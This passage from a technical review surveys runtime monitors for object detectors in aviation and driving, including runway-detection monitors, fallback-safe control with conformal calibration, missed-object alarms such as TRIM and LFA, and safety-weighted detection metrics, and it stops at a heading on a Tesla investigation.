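The predicted curves can also help keep false alarms under a limit, but the thresholds need a correction. With a limit of 0.1 FPPI, thresholds taken straight from the predictions exceeded it in about 10 of the 18 conditions. After the team added a safety factor fitted on labelled images, the thresholds stayed within the limit in all 18. Average recall was 46.2%, compared with 43.8% for a fixed threshold that was safe in every condition. When the team repeated the test with two larger detectors and a limit of 0.2, the corrected thresholds still exceeded it in four to six conditions on average. The safety factor therefore gives no guarantee, whereas conformal risk control does when the data are suitable.

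### Fog, rain and darkness together

Real conditions can occur together, and no training set contains every combination. Becker and colleagues trained another version of DOBI on 307 conditions, made from 15 effects at varying strengths and some pairs of those effects. On 650 new combinations, its predicted curves had an average error of 0.080, compared with 0.045 for single effects at new strengths and 0.211 for a prediction that ignores the image.

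A simpler method, which finds the most similar training conditions and mixes their stored curves, had an average error of 0.084 on the combinations. It was better on 54% of them but made large errors more often. The two methods differed in F1 by only about 0.001, so the choice between them hardly affects the detections.

An effect that resembles nothing in the training data is a more serious problem. When the team left Gaussian noise out of the training data, DOBI still predicted its curves fairly well, presumably because other kinds of noise remained. When they left out glass blur, DOBI's predictions were worse than the curves averaged over all conditions. A scratched lens or a failing sensor could be just as unfamiliar, and DOBI does not flag such predictions as unreliable.

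DOBI can also fail on familiar kinds of image damage. For the larger detector YOLO11-m, the best threshold on pixelated images was about 0.005, but DOBI chose zero for more than 99% of them, which led to 1.8 false alarms per image. The team suspects that DOBI's curves had too few points at very low thresholds.

Another approach maps in advance where a detector stops being good enough. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, added artificial fog, darkness, rain and snow to labelled KITTI images. They asked where three detectors kept an F1 of at least 0.65 for vehicles at a fixed confidence threshold of 0.25. Nine levels each of fog, darkness and rain give 729 combinations. Their method tests the combinations that should settle the most doubtful cases, and it needed about 69 tests on average to draw a sufficiently accurate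 boundary.

The boundaries differed a lot between detectors. YOLO11s had the highest F1 of the three on clear images (0.78), but it was the only one to fall below 0.65 at the darkest setting with medium fog, which lets 22% of the light from a car 50 metres away reach the camera. Using one detector's map to judge another raised the share of wrong decisions from 1% to 34.5%. A list of permitted weather drawn up for one detector is therefore no longer valid once a software update replaces that detector.

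The maps also depend on the scene. In 78% of weather settings, the method correctly predicted whether the detector would meet the requirement for a new view on a known route. After four tests on that view, this rose to 82%. Li and colleagues kept the confidence threshold at 0.25 throughout, so some of the failures they mapped might disappear at a lower threshold.

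## Three monitors for runway detection during landing

Camera systems can fail for reasons other than bad weather. An aircraft may approach at an angle that the designers excluded, the camera may deliver images unlike any in the training data, or the detector may get an ordinary image wrong. Dario and colleagues, from French research institutes and the aerospace company Thales, built a monitor for each of these problems and tested all three on a detector that finds the runway during landing.

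### Conditions, inputs and the model itself

Their scheme starts from three sets of images: those that fit the ODD, those that resemble the training data, and those on which this particular detector is right, which they call its model scope. Each kind of monitor looks for images outside one of these sets:

- An ODD monitor checks the operating conditions against explicit rules, usually with the help of other sensors such as GPS. Engineers can verify such rules and have them certified.
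- An input monitor looks for images that the ODD permits but that differ from the training data in appearance or content. The usual name is out-of-distribution monitor.
- An internal monitor looks for signs of error in what the detector computes, including its outputs. Dario and colleagues call this an out-of-model-scope monitor.

Researchers often call methods that read a network's internal values "out-of-distribution" methods. Dario and colleagues classify them all as internal monitors, because a strange internal value can come from a strange image or from a model that misreads a normal one, and the monitor can't be used to distinguish these causes. They also want teams to judge internal monitors only by whether they find the detector's errors, so an internal monitor shouldn't raise an alarm for an unfamiliar image that the detector handles well.

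Confidence thresholds are internal monitors under this scheme because the score is one of the model's outputs. Other internal monitors estimate uncertainty without the score, by comparing several models, running one model repeatedly with random parts switched off, or using conformal prediction. The remaining ones compare a detector's features with those of earlier correct detections, or check whether its outputs are consistent, as the flicker assertion does. Conformal methods fit the scheme loosely. The one used for French railway signals enlarges every box and rejects none, so it would act as a monitor only if the system rejected boxes that had become too large to use.

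### European aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines the ODD of a machine-learning component much as the car industry does. According to Dario and colleagues, safety authorities recommend specifying the ODD before collecting training data that represent it, and EASA and others stress the need to detect unfamiliar inputs.

The second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI (EASA, 2024) covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with people and may take decisions under human oversight (Level 2). The third issue, which EASA released for comment in June 2026 (EASA, 2026), adds "advanced automation" (Level 3), in which the human user may be far away or absent.

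EASA is still preparing formal rules. In response to the EU's AI Act, it has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet answered them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA said that the evidence for an AI system should be proportionate to its safety risk, and listed operational monitoring as part of that evidence.

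In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) objects that the framework sets high-level objectives but gives little guidance on how to turn assumptions about a whole aircraft system into an ODD for its neural network. One difficulty is that conditions depend on each other in ways that a list of separate ranges can't express. For example, the right landing speed depends on weather and visibility.

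Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the ODD from recorded conditions instead. Each recorded condition i gets an affinity αᵢ(x), which is 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 as x moves away from it. The combined affinity is

α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x)).

If a new condition has an affinity of 0.5 to each of two recorded conditions and almost none to the rest, its combined affinity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. The new condition counts as inside the ODD if this value reaches a limit fitted on further recorded data. The method captures dependencies that nobody wrote down, but it also leaves out of the ODD whatever the recordings fail to cover. An ODD monitor built this way would do much the same job as an input monitor.

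### The detector and its monitors

The runway experiment uses LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a dataset of synthetic images from Google Earth Studio and some real footage. The detector has a single class, the runway. A landing system would calculate the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image.

Dario and colleagues defined an ODD with clear daylight, good weather, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside the landing cone of exactly one runway. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 metres to 5.6 km) along the approach. It allows descent angles of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and up to 4 degrees of deviation to either side, and limits roll, pitch and yaw.

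Of LARD's 12,212 training images, 7,868 (64%) lay inside the cone. The team discarded the images outside it and split the rest by runway into 6,410 training images of 22 runways and 1,458 validation images of five. A random split would have made validation too easy because images of the same runway are very similar. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small and fast detector, for 20 epochs and set its operating threshold to 0.695, which gave the best F1 score at the strict IoU requirement of 0.7.

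The monitors work in series:

1. The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the landing cone. It doesn't check the weather or the light, because LARD doesn't record them.
2. The input monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. The team fitted a beta distribution to each property in the training images. If any property falls in the extreme tail of its distribution, such as the outer 1%, the monitor rejects the image.
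3. The detector runs, and the internal monitor examines the logits behind each detection. The team had collected the logits of correct detections on the training images, sorted them into groups and enclosed each group in a box, so that a detection outside all the boxes is suspect.

The boxes in the last step are ranges of logits, not bounding boxes in the image. Suppose each detection had two logits, and in the only group of correct detections the first ranged from 2 to 4 and the second from −3 to −1. A new detection with logits of 3 and −2 would pass, but one with 3 and 0 would set off an alarm.

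### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The experiment counts an image as an error if it contains any miss or false alarm. For n test images, the three measures are

safety gain = (errors that the monitor rejects) / n,

residual hazard = (errors that it accepts) / n,

availability cost = (correct images that it rejects) / n.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the error rate of the detector alone.

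These are simplified versions of more general measures. Guerin and colleagues start from a safety score S, which adds up how safe every later state of the system is after a given prediction, and a mission score M, which adds up progress towards its goal. Averaged over all situations in the ODD,

safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor),

residual hazard = S(perfect model) − S(with monitor),

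availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor).

In the general version, safety gain is negative if the alarms create more danger than they prevent. The simplified version can't show this, because it treats every rejection as safe. It also gives an error 5 km from the runway the same weight as one at 150 metres. Guerin and colleagues consider such simplifications unavoidable, because nobody can calculate every consequence of a prediction, but they want evaluators to state them. They also warn that the results apply only to the detector and ODD they tested.

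### Results on ordinary images

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in training. Some of these images lay outside the landing cone. The detector made an error on 20.2% of them. In the next table, the first three columns of figures come from Dario and colleagues, and the last three are calculated from those columns. All values are percentages.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Rejections that were errors | Errors among accepted images |
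|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 | | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 20.5 | 22 | 19.6 |
| Input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.1 | 21 | 19.9 |
| Internal | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 38 | 18.1 |
| ODD and input | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 34.9 | 21 | 19.5 |
| ODD and internal | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27.7 | 27 | 17.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 40.8 | 24 | 17.7 |

Together the three monitors catch almost half of the errors, but they reject 40.8% of all images. The error rate falls only from 20.2% across all images to 17.7% among the accepted ones. Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would catch errors amounting to 8.2% of all images on average, compared with 9.7% for the monitors.

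Most of that small advantage comes from the internal monitor. The detector was wrong on 38% of the images this monitor rejected, nearly twice the overall error rate of 20.2%. The figures for the ODD monitor (22%) and the input monitor (21%) are so close to the overall rate that chance could explain the difference. Inside the landing cone, the input monitor did no better than random rejection, as the detector was wrong on 19.4% of the images the monitor rejected and 19.6% of all images. Adding the input monitor to the other two increased the loss of availability by more than half without making the detector any more reliable on the accepted images.

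Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. However, monitors that reject images at random would also meet this criterion, because they would rarely reject the same ones. If each monitor caught its share of the errors independently of the others, their combined gain would be 10.2 points, slightly more than the 9.7 measured.

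Part of the ODD monitor's availability cost isn't a loss to the mission, because an aircraft outside the landing cone isn't supposed to use the system even when its detections are correct. The monitor is also meant to keep the aircraft in conditions for which the developers have evidence, a benefit the table can't show. Still, the detector was almost as reliable outside the cone as inside it, so the cone's boundary is a poor guide to where the detector fails.

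The share of rejections that were errors also determines how safe the fallback has to be. Suppose every rejection leads to an aborted landing, which carries a fraction c of the danger of an undetected error. The three monitors together then reduce overall danger only if c is below 0.24, and the internal monitor alone does so only if c is below 0.38.

A simpler check might have done nearly as well as all three monitors. The detector had a precision of 86.9% and a recall of 78.1%, which implies about 12 false detections per 100 images. There were 20 errors per 100 images, so even if each false detection was in a different image, the detector must have returned no box at all in at least 8. This estimate is rough because the published figures don't quite agree: with one runway per image, a recall of 78.1% means an error rate of at least 21.9%. Within the ODD a runway is always in view, so a rule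 that rejects empty results would catch these errors without rejecting any correct results. The internal monitor evidently didn't apply such a rule, since its safety gain was only 4.0 points. On a road, an empty result may be correct, so a monitor would need other methods to find misses.

### Noise, blur and fog

In a second test, Dario and colleagues damaged the same images with five effects at three strengths each. The recorded positions stayed the same, so the ODD monitor couldn't react to the damage, and the team tested only the other two. The table shows selected results in per cent. The shares of errors caught and images rejected are derived from the published safety gains and availability costs.

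| Damage | Detector errors | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: images rejected | Internal monitor: errors caught | Internal monitor: images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, light | 24.2 | 37 | 40 | 21 | 13 |
| Fog, heavy | 29.3 | 96 | 95 | 27 | 17 |
| Defocus blur, light | 24.6 | 30 | 34 | 22 | 14 |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1 | 100 | 100 | 22 | 21 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 16 | 19 | 16 | 17 |
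| Gaussian noise, light | 31.9 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 15 |
| Gaussian noise, heavy | 81.6 | 100 | 100 | 6 | 13 |

In many of these settings, the input monitor caught nearly every error because it rejected nearly every image. It rejected more than 94% of images in eight of the 15 settings. In all 15, the share of errors it caught was within five percentage points of the share of images it rejected, so it flagged damaged images but did not pick out the ones the detector would get wrong.

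The input monitor works well under heavy noise, where the detector is wrong on four images in five. In heavy fog, the detector is still right on 71% of the images, but the monitor rejects almost all of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. Fog is also outside this ODD, which requires clear weather, so the monitor serves as the missing weather check. An airport weather report could provide that check without using the image.

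Medium frosted blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, is more worrying because it nearly doubled the detector's error rate while the share of images rejected by the input monitor stayed at 19%. The images' brightness, saturation, entropy and edges apparently stayed within their usual ranges.

The internal monitor remained somewhat effective in fog but did worse than random rejection under noise. In heavy noise, it rejected 46% of the images that the detector got right and only 6% of those it got wrong. Dario and colleagues explain that disturbances that affect the detector also affect a monitor built on the detector's internal values. Another likely reason is that noise often left the detector with no box, so the monitor had no logits to examine. Dario and colleagues recommend first filtering out clearly damaged images with the input monitor, then using the internal monitor for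 finer decisions.

They also judge that the availability of all three monitors is still too low for safety-critical use. At 140 knots, an aircraft crosses the landing cone in about 75 seconds, and a camera recording ten frames a second takes 750 images in that time. If the internal monitor wrongly rejected 6.6% of them, as it did in the test, it would raise about 50 false alarms per landing, and almost every landing would be aborted if one alarm were enough to abort it.

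### Keeping a way out

An alarm helps only if the aircraft can still do something safe. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a controller that always keeps a fallback available, and a monitor whose miss rate can be limited over a whole run. The main test is an aircraft taxiing along a runway in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A neural network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The network doesn't detect objects, so it produces no boxes or confidence scores.

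The method needs a recovery set, a group of states in which the aircraft can stay safe without the camera. For taxiing, these are the states in which it stands still. The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. At every step it does the following:

1. It makes a normal plan and a fallback plan that relies only on sensors other than the camera.
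2. It accepts the plans only if the fallback ends in the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, whatever the disturbances and whatever the perception error, as long as both stay within set limits.
3. It takes an action with which both plans begin.
4. If an alarm sounds at the next step, it carries out the rest of the fallback plan.

The limits on perception error for the taxiing aircraft were 1.3 metres and 7 degrees. Wider limits make the controller more cautious in normal operation, because it has to allow for larger errors, while narrower limits trigger the fallback sooner.

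A simulated drone shows why the fallback has to shape normal operation. The drone lands by camera, and its fallback is to climb away, which works only from a sufficient height. When its vision failed, a controller that assumed reliable perception crashed badly, while the new controller aborted the landing and flew off. In another simulation the drone had to cross a busy road, with landing as its fallback. It slowed down before the road and crossed only once it had found a plan that would let it land on the far side. A controller that looked for a fallback only after the failure came down on the road. (Both simulations used a monitor that made no mistakes.)

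### Calibrating the alarm over a whole run

The fallback plan is guaranteed to work only if the alarm sounds no later than the first perception error outside the limits. A guarantee for single images wouldn't ensure this, because a run contains hundreds of images and successive ones are closely related. Sinha and colleagues therefore take one measurement from each calibration run, when the error first exceeds the limits. Measurements from separate runs are independent, so the usual conformal argument applies.

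Their anomaly score comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, and the size of the difference is the score. Let A be the set of scores at the first fault of each calibration run, and |A| the number of these scores. For a new score a, ignoring ties, the monitor calculates

q = (number of scores in A above a, plus 1) / (|A| + 1)

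and raises an alarm if q is at most 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted risk. With 99 faults and a δ of 5%, it raises an alarm as soon as at least five of the 99 scores lie below the new one. The probability of missing the first fault is at most

δ + 1/(|A| + 1) + TV,

which is 6% in this example if TV is zero. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the situations at the first fault differ between calibration and use, on a scale from 0 to 1.

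The team trained the neural network on 40,000 images from clear mornings and then simulated rain, snow and darkness. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The share of missed faults stayed within the permitted limit at every setting. False alarms were close to zero even when the limit was 5%, and the aircraft never left the runway when it was 10%. In more than 80% of the runs in which the fallback stopped the aircraft, the aircraft would otherwise have failed, and in the rest the stop was unnecessary.

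The guarantee holds for any anomaly score, but the number of false alarms depends on how well the score predicts perception errors. If the score were unrelated to those errors, a monitor that caught 95% of faults would also raise an alarm on about 95% of ordinary images. In the runway experiment, the input monitor's score was nearly unrelated to errors inside the landing cone, so calibrating it this way would keep the system safe but cause so many false alarms that the aircraft would almost never land.

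The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

- Developers have calibration runs with known true positions, and enough of these runs contain faults. A δ of 5% takes at least 20 faults, and 0.1% takes at least 1,000.
- Weather and other conditions vary in the same way during calibration and use. Otherwise TV is above zero, and developers generally can't tell how large it is.
- The developers collect the calibration data with the same controller, using a monitor that knows the true errors.
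- The sensors for the fallback stay accurate. In the taxiing test, this means the measured speed.
- Disturbances such as wind stay within known limits, and a safe fallback exists when the run begins.

The taxiing test also defines safety only as staying on the runway. An aircraft that brakes to a stop on an active runway meets that definition, even though it would obstruct the next aircraft to land. An aircraft on approach can't stop, so its fallback would have to be a climb, as in the drone simulation. The controller can't return to normal operation after an alarm, so even a brief false alarm would end the landing attempt.

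## Warning when a frame contains missed objects

On a road, unlike on a landing approach, a detector that reports no objects may be correct, so a monitor needs other evidence of a miss. It can use the detector's confidence scores or its activations, the intermediate values the network computes between the image and the boxes. Most earlier monitors used the scores, but more recent ones increasingly use activations because scores are often poorly calibrated and a missed object may have no box to score.

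### Accepting or rejecting an image by its scores

*Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) introduces a benchmark for detectors that can reject a whole image. The method gives each detection with score s an uncertainty of 1 − s, then averages the three lowest uncertainties to get the image's uncertainty. If the three highest scores are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the image's uncertainty is 0.10.

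Averaging over all the boxes worked less well. The detector may return up to 100 boxes for a handful of objects, and most of the low-scoring ones are noise. With a Faster R-CNN trained on street scenes, an image containing none of the detector's objects got a higher uncertainty than a street image 97% of the time when the team used the best three boxes, and 84% of the time when it used all of them. (This measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Guessing gives 50%.)

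Developers need both familiar and unfamiliar images to set the rejection threshold, but they may have no unfamiliar ones. The team made substitutes by blacking out every labelled object in the validation images. It then chose the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, the harmonic mean of the share of familiar images accepted and the share of unfamiliar ones rejected. A monitor that rejects everything scores zero on this measure, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%.

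The benchmark's final score is the harmonic mean of the balanced accuracy, the quality of detections on ordinary images, and their quality on artificially damaged ones. Quality combines the LRP error with LaECE, the localisation-aware calibration error. A detector loses points for rejecting an image with light or moderate damage, but not for rejecting a heavily damaged one.

For the driving test, Oksuz and colleagues trained detectors on one street dataset, nuImages, and tested them on 45,000 images from another, BDD100K. They also tested them on damaged copies of the BDD100K images and on 110,000 images of other subjects, such as house numbers. All values are percentages.

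| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Objects missed | Detections wrong | Objects missed, damaged images | Detections wrong, damaged images | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN variant | 91.0 | 58.1 | 13.2 | 74.7 | 12.2 | 43.0 |
| ATSS variant | 85.8 | 55.7 | 14.2 | 72.5 | 14.3 | 44.7 |

The Faster R-CNN variant missed 58.1% of the objects in the new dataset, while only 13.2% of its detections were wrong. Its calibration error was a moderate 9.5%. A planner would have received mostly correct boxes with fairly reliable scores, but no boxes for more than half of the road users.

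Rejected images get no detections, so all their objects count as missed. But the variant accepted at least 88% of the ordinary street images. If the rejected images contained an average number of objects, the variant also missed over half of the objects in the images it accepted.

The image score isn't suited to finding such misses. Distinguishing street images from images of house numbers is much easier than identifying which street images contain an undetected pedestrian. An image with three clearly visible cars also gets a low uncertainty regardless of what else the detector misses. The score still provides some information about performance, since average precision fell as uncertainty rose.

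### Traces of missed objects

Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, noticed that a traffic sign detector often responded to a sign internally even when it reported no box there. Their alarm system searches for these responses in three steps:

1. Find areas of strong activation where the detector has reported no sign.
2. For each area, record the highest activation in each of the network's 4,640 channels. (A channel is a grid of activations that responds to one kind of visual pattern.)
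3. Pass these values to a small classifier, which decides whether the area contains a missed sign.

On Belgian test images, 90% of the alarms were correct at a setting that caught 80% of the missed signs. For a separate image classifier trained on the boxes that the detector had discarded, the figure was 49%. However, the 80% is calculated only over missed signs that left an area of strong activation.

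The team then moved from single objects to whole frames. In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) trained a classifier to predict when the mean average precision (mAP) on a frame falls below a limit. The classifier's input is the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each channel in the last layer of the detector's backbone, which extracts features from the image.

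Average precision can change sharply between two nearly identical frames, which causes needless alarms. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) therefore predicts average precision for ten successive frames together, as one of five bands from worst to best. Neither the single-frame nor the ten-frame prediction directly tests for misses, because average precision can stay high when a detector overlooks one pedestrian in a group.

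### TRIM and successive laser scans

TRIM, published in October 2026, predicts whether the detector is missing at least one object. Yatbaz and colleagues built it for CenterPoint, a detector that finds objects in laser scans, without changing the detector. TRIM calculates the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles of every channel at chosen points in the detector's network. The best version uses two points, which gives 1,920 numbers per scan. A small network combines the numbers from the current scan and the previous three, a span of 1.5 seconds, into a probability of a missed object. TRIM raises an alarm if this probability reaches a set threshold.

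The training labels cover a corridor that extends 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. A scan counts as an error if any road user in the corridor has no detection of the same class within 3 metres that scores at least about 0.1. The team trained TRIM on 560 nuScenes recordings and tested it on 150 others. The test recordings contained 6,019 scans, 918 of which had a miss.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of scans with a miss |
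|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence score | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance to the 50 most similar error-free scans | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| TRIM, one scan | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| TRIM, four scans | 0.704 | 75.9% |

Using successive scans helped only a little. In a version that read three points in the network, two scans worked almost as well as eight. That version also predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as current ones, perhaps because an object the detector misses now is likely to stay missed.

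False alarms are a serious problem at any useful setting. The last column of the next table is calculated from the number of scans with and without a miss.

| Scans with a miss caught | Scans without a miss that set off an alarm | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

An alarm on every scan would be correct 15% of the time. At two scans a second, catching 80% of the scans that contain a miss produces about 51 false alarms a minute, or one on 43% of all scans. No car could brake or hand over control that often. Yatbaz and colleagues propose TRIM as a low-overhead source of additional evidence for a larger monitoring system, and these results seem to support no more than that.

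### A stronger test of the scores

TRIM's evaluation includes only a weak comparison with confidence scores. TRIM is trained on thousands of labelled misses, while the baseline uses only the highest score in the scan and is not trained on any.

To make better use of the scores, Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained a classifier on them to predict whether a camera image contained a missed object. They compared it with classifiers trained on activations for the same task, including their own method, LFA, which learns how much weight to give each of four backbone layers. The table gives AUROC.

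| Dataset and detector | Confidence scores | Last layer | Four layers (LFA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

Activations had a clear advantage on KITTI. On BDD100K, which is larger and more varied, the scores beat the last layer and came within two points of LFA. The scores evidently contain considerable information about misses, even though a missed object may have no score of its own. For example, a classifier can learn that images with many medium-confidence boxes often contain objects the detector missed.

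LFA's advantage looks larger at the chosen alarm threshold. With Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, LFA failed to flag 3% of the images with missed objects, compared with 17% for the scores. But the published F1 values imply that about 69% of LFA's alarms were correct, compared with 73% for the scores, so part of the difference comes from LFA raising more alarms.

### Conditions absent from the monitor's training

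A monitor is most useful in conditions that its developers didn't foresee, but its own training may no longer apply in those conditions. In the per-frame study, Rahman and colleagues trained the detector and monitor on one dataset and tested them on another. Each cell gives the AUROC for a detector with a smaller backbone, then for one with a larger backbone.

| Training data | Test data | Average confidence score | Activations |
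|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 0.320 / 0.358 | 0.902 / 0.846 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K | 0.653 / 0.665 | 0.820 / 0.795 |
| KITTI | BDD100K | 0.623 / 0.710 | 0.856 / 0.825 |
| BDD100K | KITTI | 0.507 / 0.566 | 0.696 / 0.587 |

Activations did better in all eight comparisons, but in the last one the advantage shrank to 0.02. The advantage also depended on how the team summarised the activations. When the larger detector moved from KITTI to BDD100K, the maximum of each channel alone gave 0.686, less than the average score. Developers who have no labels from the new conditions can't check which summary will work there.

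The ten-frame monitor performed better. Rahman and colleagues used separate datasets for training the detector, training the monitor and testing. The monitor assigned the wrong performance band to 18% to 35% of the windows, compared with 39% to 59% for a classifier based on the boxes' scores, sizes and overlaps.

The sign alarm also worked in unfamiliar conditions. Rahman and colleagues had trained it only on Belgian signs without added weather. At the setting that caught 80% of misses, 91% of its alarms were correct on German signs and 77% on Belgian signs in simulated fog. The fog figure somewhat overstates the alarm's performance because the detector missed about 60% of the signs in fog, compared with 25% without it. When misses are more common, a larger share of alarms will be correct even if the classifier is no better.

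A more recent method lost most of its advantage. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares a detector's activations with features from DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and treats disagreement between them as a sign that the detector has missed a person. On COCO photographs, the detector found 64.3% of all people. It found 84.5% of the people in images that the monitor accepted, compared with about 65% in images accepted by three methods that measure only how unusual the activations are.

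On six kinds of unfamiliar images, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the average was 34.2%, compared with 32.8% for the best of those three. In bad weather alone, it was 71.4% compared with 68.3%. The monitor accepted images in which the detector still missed most of the people, so its alarm threshold didn't carry over to unfamiliar images.

A detector's activations often reveal missed objects that a simple summary of its confidence scores would hide, including in new places and weather, but the size of the advantage is unpredictable. DOBI, Becker and colleagues' method for inferring a detector's recall from its activations, showed a similar weakness on a kind of blur absent from its training. Yatbaz and colleagues tested TRIM on only one dataset and one detector, so its performance in unfamiliar conditions is unknown.

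### Judging the camera without the detector

A monitor can also ignore the detector and assess the image itself. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a network to recognise twelve problems in images from driver-assistance cameras, such as fog, glare, motion blur and dirt on the lens. It estimates the severity sᵢ of each problem on a scale from 0 to 1 and combines them into a health index:

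H = Πᵢ (1 − sᵢ)^aᵢ

The exponent aᵢ is larger for more dangerous problems. A blocked lens has an exponent of 1.84, so a severity of 0.3 lowers the index to 0.52, which is in the critical range below 0.6. Image compression has an exponent of 0.76, so the same severity lowers the index only to 0.76.

Aher added each problem to KITTI images in steps of increasing severity and compared the monitor's warnings with the performance of a YOLOv8 detector. For seven problems, the detector eventually lost at least 20% of its average precision. The monitor warned before that point in all seven cases, by an average of 0.47 severity units. The severity scale is artificial, and how much time this gives depends on the problem, since fog may take minutes to thicken that much but mud can cover a lens at once.

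The monitor also warned about the other five problems, although none of them brought the detector to the failure point. A long lead can be a drawback too. For compression, the lead was 0.9 units, so the car would receive warnings over almost the whole range in which the detector still worked acceptably. The correlation between the index and average precision was only 0.25 for a blocked lens, the problem with the largest exponent.

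The monitor recognised the weather in real images of fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84%, but the test didn't measure whether its warnings matched the detector's misses. This kind of monitor can report a dirty lens before the detector starts to fail, but it can't flag a half-hidden pedestrian whom the detector misses in a clear image.

### Weighting misses by their danger

All these monitors treat misses too uniformly. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object a weight based on its distance from the vehicle d, how close it will pass if both keep their present velocities r, and the time until then t. Each quantity has a limit beyond which it no longer counts. For distance, with a limit D, the partial weight is

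κ_d = max(0, 1 − (d/D)²).

The other two partial weights have the same form, and the total is

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t).

Suppose the limits are 30 metres for d, 10 metres for r and 8 seconds for t. A car 20 metres away that will pass within 2 metres in 2 seconds gets a weight of almost 1. A car 24 metres away that is moving away gets a weight of 0.36, which comes only from its distance. Safety-weighted recall is roughly the weight of the detected objects divided by the weight of all objects. If the detector finds only one of the two cars, ordinary recall is 50%, but safety-weighted recall is 26% if it finds the departing car and 74% if it finds the approaching one. A matching version of precision penalises a false detection in the vehicle's path more than one far to the side.

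The weights can change which detector looks best. Ceccarelli and Montecchi ranked nine detectors on nuScenes under 1,500 combinations of limits. When a detection within 4 metres of a car counted as correct, the ranking differed from the average-precision ranking in 1,425 combinations. When the detection had to be within 0.5 metres, it differed in 567.

The formula always gives an object on an exact collision course the full weight of 1, even if it is far away and approaching slowly. The weights also don't account for the vehicle's planned actions. *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) compared them with a measure of how much a planner's expected path changes when the planner receives the detected objects instead of the real ones. After tests that included deliberately added misses and false alarms, the paper recommended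 using both because each measures a different aspect of safety.

TRIM's corridor is a rough form of such weighting. It gives full weight to a truck driving away 50 metres ahead and none to a pedestrian 6 metres to the side who is about to step into the road. Kaul and colleagues found that most perception errors are harmless, so many of TRIM's correct alarms are probably for misses that wouldn't affect the car.

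Developers can calculate the weight of a missed object in labelled recordings, although the car itself can't. They could use these weights to train a monitor to raise an alarm only for misses above a certain weight. However, only 3,040 of TRIM's 22,507 training scans contained any miss, and a stricter definition of a miss would probably leave far fewer examples to learn from.

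## Tesla's camera degradation warnings under federal investigation

Tesla cars with Full Self-Driving (FSD) software already use a camera monitor on public roads. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it at all times. It relies on cameras alone to detect other road users. When glare, fog or dust impairs those cameras, software that regulators call the degradation detection system is supposed to detect the problem and warn the driver, so that the driver can take over.

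The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating whether this monitor is defective. NHTSA can order a recall, whereas the NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, can only make recommendations.

### Nine crashes

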